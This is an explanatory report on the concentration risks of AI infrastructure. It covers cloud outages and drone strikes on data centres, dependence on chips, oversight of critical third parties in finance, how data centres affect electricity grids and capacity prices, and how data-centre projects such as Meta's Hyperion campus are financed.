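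During a Google Cloud outage in London, the digital bank Revolut lost most of its services, including card payments and cash withdrawals. The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026) reported disruption for Revolut users in Singapore. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the outage also affected customers of Lloyds bank, the parcel company DPD and the property site Rightmove.

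Other Google outages followed a similar pattern. In July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time at another London data centre (Google Cloud, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability*, 2022). In April 2023, a water leak at a Paris site made some pages of Google's management console unavailable worldwide (Google Cloud, 2023). An outage in the Netherlands in July 2026 lasted almost 15 hours, far longer than London's. A fault on the electricity grid also knocked out cooling, and Google had to shut down equipment to prevent damage (w.media, *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone*, 2026). These cases don't give a failure rate, but they suggest that assuming failures are independent makes a total outage look much rarer than it is.

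### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, and confirmed the drone strikes the next day. Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* quotes the company describing structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

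*Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports that the strikes significantly impaired two of the three availability zones in the UAE region. A service that keeps running when one zone fails may still go down when two do. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Google restored power in London in under an hour and a half, but AWS warned that recovery in the Gulf would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

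Separate zones protect well against a fire or flood, which is unlikely to reach two of them at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. Data centres in a war zone therefore share a risk even if they have no cables or software in common. The best protection is a copy in another country, where data laws allow it.

### Why sites cluster, and who insures them

Zones are close together so that data can be copied between them quickly. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so two sites 50 km apart can confirm a copied transaction in roughly half a millisecond. Between Virginia and London, about 6,000 km apart, the round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds. A bank can therefore wait for confirmation of every entry much more easily within one metropolitan area than across an ocean. Many customers keep a live copy nearby and a slightly delayed one far away. If a whole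 region fails, they can lose the most recent entries, which had not yet reached the distant copy.

AI training doesn't need to be close to users, so companies can build wherever they find land and power. This spreads data centres over more places but puts more equipment in each. The Colossus data centres in Memphis held almost 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a tornado there could destroy more computing power than many ordinary data centres hold together.

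Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of exposure to a single event. Suppose an insurer covers $500 million of damage at each of 20 campuses, and each campus has a one-in-500 chance of total destruction in a year. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $20 million a year, wherever the campuses are. If they are far apart, the chance of losing two or more in the same year is about one in 1,350. If they all lie in the path of the same storm, the insurer has a one-in-500 chance of owing $10 billion at once. To survive that loss, it needs far more capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) than it would if the campuses were far apart.

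A software failure can lead thousands of businesses to claim for lost income on the same day, even without physical damage. Many policies limit this exposure with a waiting period of eight hours or more, which would exclude an outage as short as London's. Standard property policies also exclude war, so an owner without special cover would have to pay for damage like that in the Gulf. Insurance spreads losses from local accidents well, but these limits leave customers and owners with much of the loss from events that affect many of them at once, which matter most here.

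### Chip factories and chip software

Almost every AI chip depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). If TSMC stopped production, installed chips would keep running, unlike in a cloud outage, and the stoppage would mainly affect growth. At its 2025 pace, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 35 million in six months. If deliveries stopped at the start of that period, the stock would stay at 20 million, and developers would have finished buildings with no chips to put in them. However, chips already on their way would delay the shortage by some months.

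TSMC has recovered quickly from natural disasters. After the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, the company reported that more than 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours. A blockade or war would be much harder to recover from, since Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and the factories also need foreign materials and machine parts. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but a new factory takes years to build and equip. Companies can stockpile finished chips to protect themselves, although the chips lose value as newer models arrive.

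Chip software is another shared dependency. Most programs that run on Nvidia chips depend on Nvidia's drivers and its CUDA software, so a faulty driver or a security flaw could affect chips at many clouds at once. Ordinary computers had a similar failure in July 2024, when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, recalled the outage in its speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*. The comparison is imperfect, because a careful operator tests a driver on a few machines before installing it everywhere, and a bad driver doesn't usually destroy the chip. Google's and Amazon's own chips use different software, so they give some protection against a fault in Nvidia's.

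Staged installation is less effective at containing security flaws, because attackers can exploit them before it is finished. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI greatly increases how many such flaws are found and how quickly, and that this can turn weaknesses in widely used software and cloud services into a problem for the whole financial system. The same tools also help defenders, and large providers have the staff to use them.

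### Large operators and small ones

A big provider's outage makes the news, while a small company's server failure usually does not, so a list of famous outages makes large providers look worse than they are. In the DynamoDB outage, AWS engineers took less than an hour, in the middle of the night, to trace the problem to the service's directory entries. Customers could keep working in other AWS regions, and AWS changed its software worldwide afterwards. Few companies that run their own servers could do any of this.

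In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Recovery took weeks. All large cloud companies offer copies in another region as a standard service, though one fire does not prove that they are safer in general.

Moving to a shared cloud provider can make an economy's payment system more fragile even when it makes every bank more reliable. Suppose 100 banks each run their own systems, and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one bank is down at any moment. If all 100 move to a cloud provider that is down only 0.1% of the time, each bank's downtime falls from about 88 hours a year to about nine. But all 100 banks are down during the same nine hours, so customers cannot use a card from another bank instead.

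The example exaggerates the danger, because real providers rarely fail everywhere at once. The London outage centred on one zone of one provider, and the AWS outage on one region. Many banks also keep some of their own equipment. If the provider's regions are independent, banks can get most of the gain in reliability with little of the shared risk.

### Training can wait, live services cannot

An outage affects training an AI model very differently from answering users' requests. During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other information needed to continue. After a failure, engineers restart from the last checkpoint. If the system saves one every hour, the company loses at most an hour of computing, plus the time needed for repairs and the restart. Training runs on thousands of chips stop often. While training its largest Llama 3 model,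 Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

A live service cannot wait for an outage to end, because a fraud check on a card payment is of little use six hours late. But live services are easier to move than large training runs. Providers can run copies of a trained model in many places, each on a fairly small number of chips, while a large training run may need tens of thousands of closely connected chips that only a few sites have. A long outage at one of those sites delays the next model, but existing models keep working elsewhere.

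A provider can move a live service only if the destination has spare capacity. If the provider divides the work equally among three zones, each must run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity so that the other two can take over when one fails. At 90% use, the failure of one zone would leave the other two with work equal to 135% of their capacity. Spare AI chips are expensive to keep. A 200 MW campus contains about $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so leaving a third of it idle would tie up almost $1.9 billion. A provider has a strong incentive to sell that reserve when customers have booked the rest of its chips.

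A lab that loses a site can partly make up for it by pausing a training run at another site and using those chips to answer users, if the chips suit the task and the model is already there. This helps the lab and its customers, but not a bank or hospital that rents from the same cloud, because long contracts give the lab the right to those chips. A customer that needs guaranteed capacity after a failure has to reserve it beforehand and pay for it in ordinary times.

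### Oversight of suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising these shared dependencies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly and that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption". It attributed the rise partly to more capable AI agents and open-weight models, and said that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, also warned about heavy reliance on a few suppliers. Neither the AWS outage nor the London one caused a financial crisis, but the worry is that a longer outage could. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trouble at a shared provider could undermine confidence more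 broadly.

Financial firms rely on outside suppliers for AI as well as for cloud services. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In October 2025 the FSB found that financial firms worldwide still made little use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in critical functions. The findings are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that an AI outage would now cause British firms real trouble without necessarily stopping payments.

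Britain's regime for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier, usually on regulators' recommendation, if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee only the supplier's services that matter to finance, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

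The first four companies designated as critical third parties, in July 2026, were the British or European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Google Cloud's London zone failed three months after the company was designated. That is too soon to judge the regime, but the failure gives regulators a good first case. They can ask whether other sites use the same generator controls and whether the remaining zones have enough spare capacity.

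The European Union's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities use these to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most. They can then examine a supplier's governance, risk management and resilience, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains. The authorities had designated 19 suppliers when Katten published *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. The authorities issue recommendations to the supplier, and national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. This would be difficult to do with a large cloud provider because there are few alternatives.

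The registers can reveal dependencies that no single bank could see, such as many firms relying on the same region. According to UK Finance, the banking trade body, the Bank of England is also considering tests that simulate disruption at many firms at once, and it expects important suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury has not designated them. Form3, one of the newly designated companies, already runs its payment services on several clouds at the same time. Regulators can encourage more firms to do this, but each firm must then pay for capacity at more than one provider. Regulators have less influence further up the supply chain because Britain's nine designated companies include no chipmaker or independent AI lab.

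## What the projects do to electricity systems

Large data centre campuses need more generating capacity than some regions have, and other customers may end up paying for the lines and substations that utilities build for them. Data centres can also disturb the grid suddenly, as happened in Northern Virginia when dozens of them switched to backup power at the same moment.

### A customer the size of a city

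In a city that uses 1,000 MW, the demand comes from hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses. It rises in the morning and falls at night, and grid operators can forecast it well because so many separate decisions average out. An AI campus can draw the same 1,000 MW day and night at one point on the grid, under one set of automatic controls that can disconnect the campus within seconds.

Generation and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden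 loss of an equally large amount of demand.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, the American grid abruptly lost demand from data centres when they switched to backup power. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, traces the loss to a failed surge protector on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's own protection worked correctly. But many data centres count voltage dips, and a typical setting moves the site to backup power after three within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand.

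The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of data centre demand then disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was roughly 1,500 MW, all of it data centre demand, from 60 sites according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Frequency peaked at a harmless 60.047 hertz, but operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. Each site had sensibly protected its own computers, but they disconnected together because their controls followed similar rules, regardless of who owned them.

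PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., lost about 1,500 MW of demand again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW, its largest such event so far. PJM reported that a mechanical failure had taken another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to the local utility's preliminary figures, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power first. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Losses spread between banks in a similar way in Haldane and May's model.

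PJM cut generation and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes, against a standard of 30, so the grid could still absorb a loss of this size. But an ordinary fault had caused it, and the amount of load lost at once had more than doubled in two years. Changing the data centres' own settings would fix much of the problem. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the sites were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Wind and solar equipment once had the same problem, and PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for it in 2019.

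Data centres do not yet have binding rules of this kind. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, which set out seven actions for utilities and grid operators. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had seen large drops and strong oscillations in demand that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reports that answers to an earlier alert showed companies generally lacked adequate procedures. The seven actions are not mandatory, and Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies face no penalty for failing to take them.

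Six days before the 3,800 MW event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first of them by the end of 2026. The draft standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first phase leaves out the most important requirement, how deep a dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

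### The price of spare capacity

A grid needs enough power stations to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year. Some of them run for only a few hours and often can't earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. PJM therefore holds capacity auctions, in which generators promise to be available in a future year in return for a payment for every megawatt, whether or not they run. Customers who promise to cut their use on request can also take part. PJM uses a forecast of peak demand to work out how much capacity it needs, accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every successful bidder in an area the same price.

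PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the results for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. The reserve margin is the capacity beyond expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total value | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
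| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

A year of capacity for 1,000 MW costs about $10.6 million at the 2024/25 price and $118.6 million at the latest one (the daily price per MW × 1,000 × 365). The increase is unlikely to deter the owner of a gigawatt campus that costs $41 billion to build. It matters far more to everyone else, because the same price applies to all the capacity in the auction. When data centres push the price up, households also pay more for power stations that have been running for decades. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that capacity made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% in 2024.

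Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that forecast demand from data centres accounted for an estimated $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the latest capacity auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four. In the auction for 2027/28, unbuilt data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the sector, Utility Dive reported. If those projects are late or never open, customers will still have paid for the capacity.

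Data centres are not the only cause of the increase. PJM changed how it credits power stations from 2025/26, which reduced the amount of capacity that generators could offer. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, an analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, blame PJM's auction design and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This figure and the monitor's can overlap because the monitor estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centres under PJM's rules, while SemiAnalysis estimates what they would have cost under a better model. Forecast demand from data centres raises costs more if the model also overstates how much capacity each one needs.

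High prices should attract new power stations, but so far very few have come. The latest auction secured only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation, about half of what a one-gigawatt campus uses. PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target, which allows for one shortage every ten years. PJM (2026) says the shortfall means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily a failure to meet demand.

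A cap limited prices in all three of the most recent auctions, but removing it from the latest one would have added little supply in the short run. PJM simulated that auction without the cap, using the same offers. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM bought only 77 MW more. Almost all the extra money would have gone to power stations that were already in the auction. Generators might have made different offers if they had expected higher prices, so the simulation is weak evidence about the long run.

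New Jersey's utility regulator investigated why new electricity supply has been so slow to arrive. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) points to difficulties with permits and sites, and to an equipment shortage that has made gas plants much more expensive. It also finds that the auctions set prices for too short a period. Each auction fixes the price for one year, but developers have to finance plants that will run for decades without knowing how many data centres will open or how the auction rules will change.

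### Who pays if the campus closes

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so the network costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000 MW campus running continuously buys another 8.8 billion. If the new lines needed to serve it add $300 million a year, the average cost falls to about 4.5 cents. But if the campus closes while the utility is still paying for those lines, the remaining customers pay 6.5 cents, compared with 5 cents before the campus opened.

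Growth in electricity demand seems to lower rates while existing plants and lines can serve it, but may raise them once a region has to build more. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy, Barbose and colleagues, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024. Average prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, because utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. However, many grids had spare capacity in those years, and an average over all customers can hide higher bills for households. The study period also ended before record capacity prices took effect in June 2025 in PJM, the grid region that includes New Jersey. New Jersey's average bills rose by 17–20% that year, partly because of those prices.

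Many utilities now protect other customers with minimum-payment tariffs. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Companies must also show that they can afford the payments, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel. Requests to connect to AEP Ohio's network then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, which suggests that many of the requests had been speculative.

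In the example above, a minimum payment that covered 85% of the $300 million would leave other customers paying about 5.2 cents after the campus closed, instead of 6.5. Power lines usually last several decades and can outlast the contract, after which other customers would pay the full 6.5 cents. The minimum payment also depends on the company's ability to pay it. If that company is a special-purpose vehicle with one building and one tenant, the utility needs cash, a bank guarantee or a promise from a parent company to be sure of collecting.

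Federal regulators want more consistent protection for ratepayers from the costs of large loads. In June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for these loads (Wilson and Li, 2026, in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asks PJM to adopt standard cost-recovery agreements or explain why it doesn't need them. In a later filing, the Department of Energy urged PJM to track which projects companies delay, shrink or cancel, so that it can charge the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

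Tariffs for lines and substations do not stop a campus from raising the capacity auction price for everyone before it opens. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring thinks they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. They would then pay the higher price themselves, and other customers would not pay for capacity that turned out to be unnecessary.

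PJM has instead planned a one-time "backstop" purchase to make up its shortfall. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). By November the purchase had shrunk from 6,800 MW to possibly as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The lower forecasts are good for reliability, but they also show how risky it would have been to sign 15-year contracts based on the July figures.

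### Data centres that can use less

Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours and have spare capacity for most of the year. A campus that cut its use during those peak hours could connect without a matching new power station. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris et al., 2025), estimated how much demand could be added this way. It added a constant new load to hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in each of 22 areas that cover about 95% of the US peak. The new load had to cut back whenever the total would have exceeded the area's existing seasonal peak.

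With cuts equal to 0.25% of the new load's potential annual use, the grids could take 76 GW of it. They could take 98 GW with cuts of 0.5% and 126 GW with cuts of 1%. For a 1,000 MW campus, 0.25% equals about 22 hours at full power, but the cuts would mostly be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours of the year and last a little under two hours on average.

PJM could take about 18 GW at the 0.5% level. Its own forecast expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030, so flexibility could in principle cover more than half. The real figure is probably lower, because the study left out transmission limits, and a campus in Northern Virginia cannot use spare capacity that the lines cannot deliver. The study also assumed power stations would be available as planned and every new customer would cut back when asked.

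The cost of flexibility to the campus looks modest. A gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $28 billion, or $4.7 billion a year over a six-year life, so leaving it idle 0.5% of the time wastes about $23 million a year. The company would lose more than that in revenue. But if flexibility let the company avoid buying capacity, it could save up to $118.6 million a year at the latest capacity price. Connecting to the grid a year earlier might be worth much more than either.

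There is some field evidence that data centres can cut their power use on request. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun, Megrue and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the software company Emerald AI on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Users labelled each job by how much delay it could tolerate, and the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and left the urgent ones alone. During a period of high demand on the local grid, it cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, without batteries or new hardware, and kept every job within its agreed limits. The reduction was gradual, because a sudden one would have caused the problem seen in Virginia.

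The 256 chips together draw about 0.1 MW, and a gigawatt campus draws roughly 10,000 times as much. The trial also used a chosen mix of jobs. A campus that mostly answers users' requests has fewer jobs it can pause, although it can send some requests to another region. In October 2025, Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners announced a much larger test, a 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, designed from the start to be flexible in its power use and due to open in 2026. Google has agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce AI work at some sites when their grids are short of power.

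High prices alone have not produced much flexibility. Customers who promised to cut their use supplied about 7,000 MW in PJM's latest auction, about 280 MW less than in the previous one. PJM tried to require flexibility with a plan to cut off large loads first if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC does want grid operators to offer a service for customers who volunteer to limit their use. PJM has since proposed to study large loads and new power stations in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That review could show earlier where a flexible campus would fit.

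### Bringing their own power

Some developers build power stations next to their data centres. xAI ran its first Memphis data centre partly on mobile gas turbines before the local grid could supply enough power. A campus that makes all its own electricity doesn't raise its neighbours' capacity prices or need new transmission lines. If it can also export power in an emergency, it makes the grid stronger.

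Most campuses with their own power plant also want a grid connection in case the plant fails. A 1,000 MW campus with a 1,000 MW plant may draw nothing from the grid for months and then need the full 1,000 MW within minutes. A grid that has to be ready for that needs nearly as much reserve as if the plant did not exist. The plant relieves the grid only if it has spare units of its own, or if the campus agrees to shut down when the plant does. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to reform its rules for data centres that share a site with a power station, as BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes. The reforms include new services meant for customers who can limit what they take from the grid.

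On-site gas plants also depend on pipelines. An efficient plant producing 1,000 MW burns about 160 million cubic feet of gas a day, and few sites can store more than a small part of that. In Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM lost about 47,000 MW of generating capacity at the worst point, nearly a quarter of its total, and gas plants accounted for about 70% of the loss. Wells, pipelines, and plant equipment froze. A campus with its own gas plant could lose power in the same storm as the grid that backs it up, though stored diesel would protect it for a few days.

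Gas turbines are another bottleneck. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large ones, and they have orders booked years ahead. While their factories are full, a turbine sold to a data centre is one a utility cannot buy, so the data centre gets power sooner but total electricity supply hardly changes. On-site gas adds to supply if the orders persuade manufacturers to expand, or if developers use smaller engines that utilities would not have bought.

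The batteries already inside data centres usually last only minutes, long enough to start a generator. With different settings, they could carry a site through a brief voltage dip and let it return to the grid smoothly. Four-hour batteries would cover most of the cuts in the Duke study, so they are a good alternative to pausing the computers, but they would run out early in a cold spell that lasted several days.

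Restarting a closed nuclear reactor adds supply that does not depend on gas. A 20-year contract with Microsoft and a federal loan support the restart of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At 835 MW, it would cover about an eighth of PJM's latest shortfall. Google has a similar agreement for the smaller Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Only a few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Contracts with reactors that are still operating, such as Amazon's for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, can help keep them open. But these contracts add no new electricity, so other customers have to get their supply elsewhere.

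## How the projects are financed, and where the debt sits

Utilities that build power lines for a data center campus, and lenders that finance it, want a company with money to back the special-purpose vehicle that signed the contract. Much of AI finance therefore involves using a hyperscaler's credit to support a project while keeping the project's debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Funding ranges from the hyperscaler's own cash to loans whose repayment depends on one contract and one batch of chips.

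| Source of money | Who holds the claim | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash | The hyperscaler's shareholders | The shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | The shareholders, then the bondholders if the whole company cannot pay |
| Leases | The landlord and its lenders | The hyperscaler while the lease runs, then the landlord |
| Joint ventures | Funds that own part of the project, and buyers of its bonds | The owners, then any guarantor up to its limit, then the bondholders |
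| Private credit | Credit funds, life insurers | The project's owners, then the lenders who are last in line |
| Asset-backed securities | Investors in each slice of the debt | Holders of the lowest slice |
| Loans secured on chips | Credit funds, banks | The neocloud's shareholders, then the lenders |

### From cash to chip loans

Hyperscalers still buy most of their computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders mainly finance buildings and power. A November 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that data centre builders were relying more on debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Chipmakers could still pay for their own expansion.

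Corporate bonds are the simplest way to borrow. The whole company owes the money, so a single failed campus doesn't stop repayment. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) reports that hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with maturities of more than five years. The US Federal Reserve, which counts a wider group of borrowers, found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade debt sold by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

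Some hyperscalers are safer borrowers than others. At the end of 2025, the rating agency S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top rating, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA−. Oracle was far below them at BBB, two steps above junk. The price of insurance against default rose for the group during the borrowing boom, and BIS found that it rose most for the lower-rated companies.

When a hyperscaler leases a data center, the landlord borrows against the promised rent. The hyperscaler records the lease as a liability only when it begins, often years after signing. The landlord's loans can lose value before then if construction runs late. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico a notice seeking to defer payments if the campus was not ready in 2028. Traders then quoted the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of $1.6–2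 billion, according to press reports collected in *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Oracle said that such notices do not by themselves mean a project is late.

In a joint venture, the hyperscaler shares ownership with investment funds, and the venture does the borrowing. EnterpriseAM's *Big Tech has pushed over USD 120 bn of AI data-center debt* summarises a Financial Times analysis which found that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data centre financing into special-purpose vehicles, with Oracle accounting for about two-thirds of it. Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and Blue Owl supplied much of the money. Oracle's large share fits its credit rating, since it has the least room to add debt of its own.

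Private credit funds lend to many of these vehicles, usually without publishing the terms. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates private credit for AI at about $200 billion, though the market is hard to measure. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that private credit will supply about $800 billion in 2025–2028, roughly 70% of the outside debt.

Asset-backed securities turn a pool of loans or leases into bonds that investors buy in slices. Suppose the lowest slice of a $1 billion pool is $100 million. If the pool loses $60 million, holders of that slice lose 60% of their money and other investors lose nothing. If the pool loses $250 million, they lose everything and holders of the next slice lose $150 million. Chicago Booth estimates that infrastructure and asset-backed securities together provide about $60 billion, and that specialist computing companies have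 borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

Morgan Stanley expects equity to fund about 60% of the whole buildout and debt to fund 40%. That average understates the risk in the buildings, because much of the equity pays for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and power systems.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana, combines several of these arrangements. It should have a capacity of about 2 GW. Meta, originally the sole owner, sold 80% to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, raised $27 billion in October 2025. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the venture's bonds run for about 24 years.

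Van Nieuwerburgh values the whole investment at about $30 billion, so debt covers roughly 90% of it. By the same measure, Meta's own debt ratio was 25% at the end of 2025. The $30 billion apparently doesn't include the chips, because at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power for 2 GW would cost about $26 billion and computing equipment another $56 billion.

The owners' $3 billion would cover only a 10% fall in the project's value. Lenders accepted so little protection because Meta backs the project. According to slides from Columbia Business School, Meta is the developer and pays for delays and overruns. It is also the only tenant, and has signed five consecutive four-year leases that run from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049.

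Meta can leave all or part of the campus at each renewal. The four-year term suits Meta because a generation of computing equipment lasts about that long, but lenders need to know that someone will pay for two decades. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the venture puts the campus up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the sale price is below an agreed amount.

The guarantee is capped at about $28 billion, according to the Cape Fear Advisors analysis of company filings. *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* (2026), a blog post, reports that the cap falls over time and that the guarantee covers the first 16 years. If so, the guarantee covers all four dates on which Meta could leave early: 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045.

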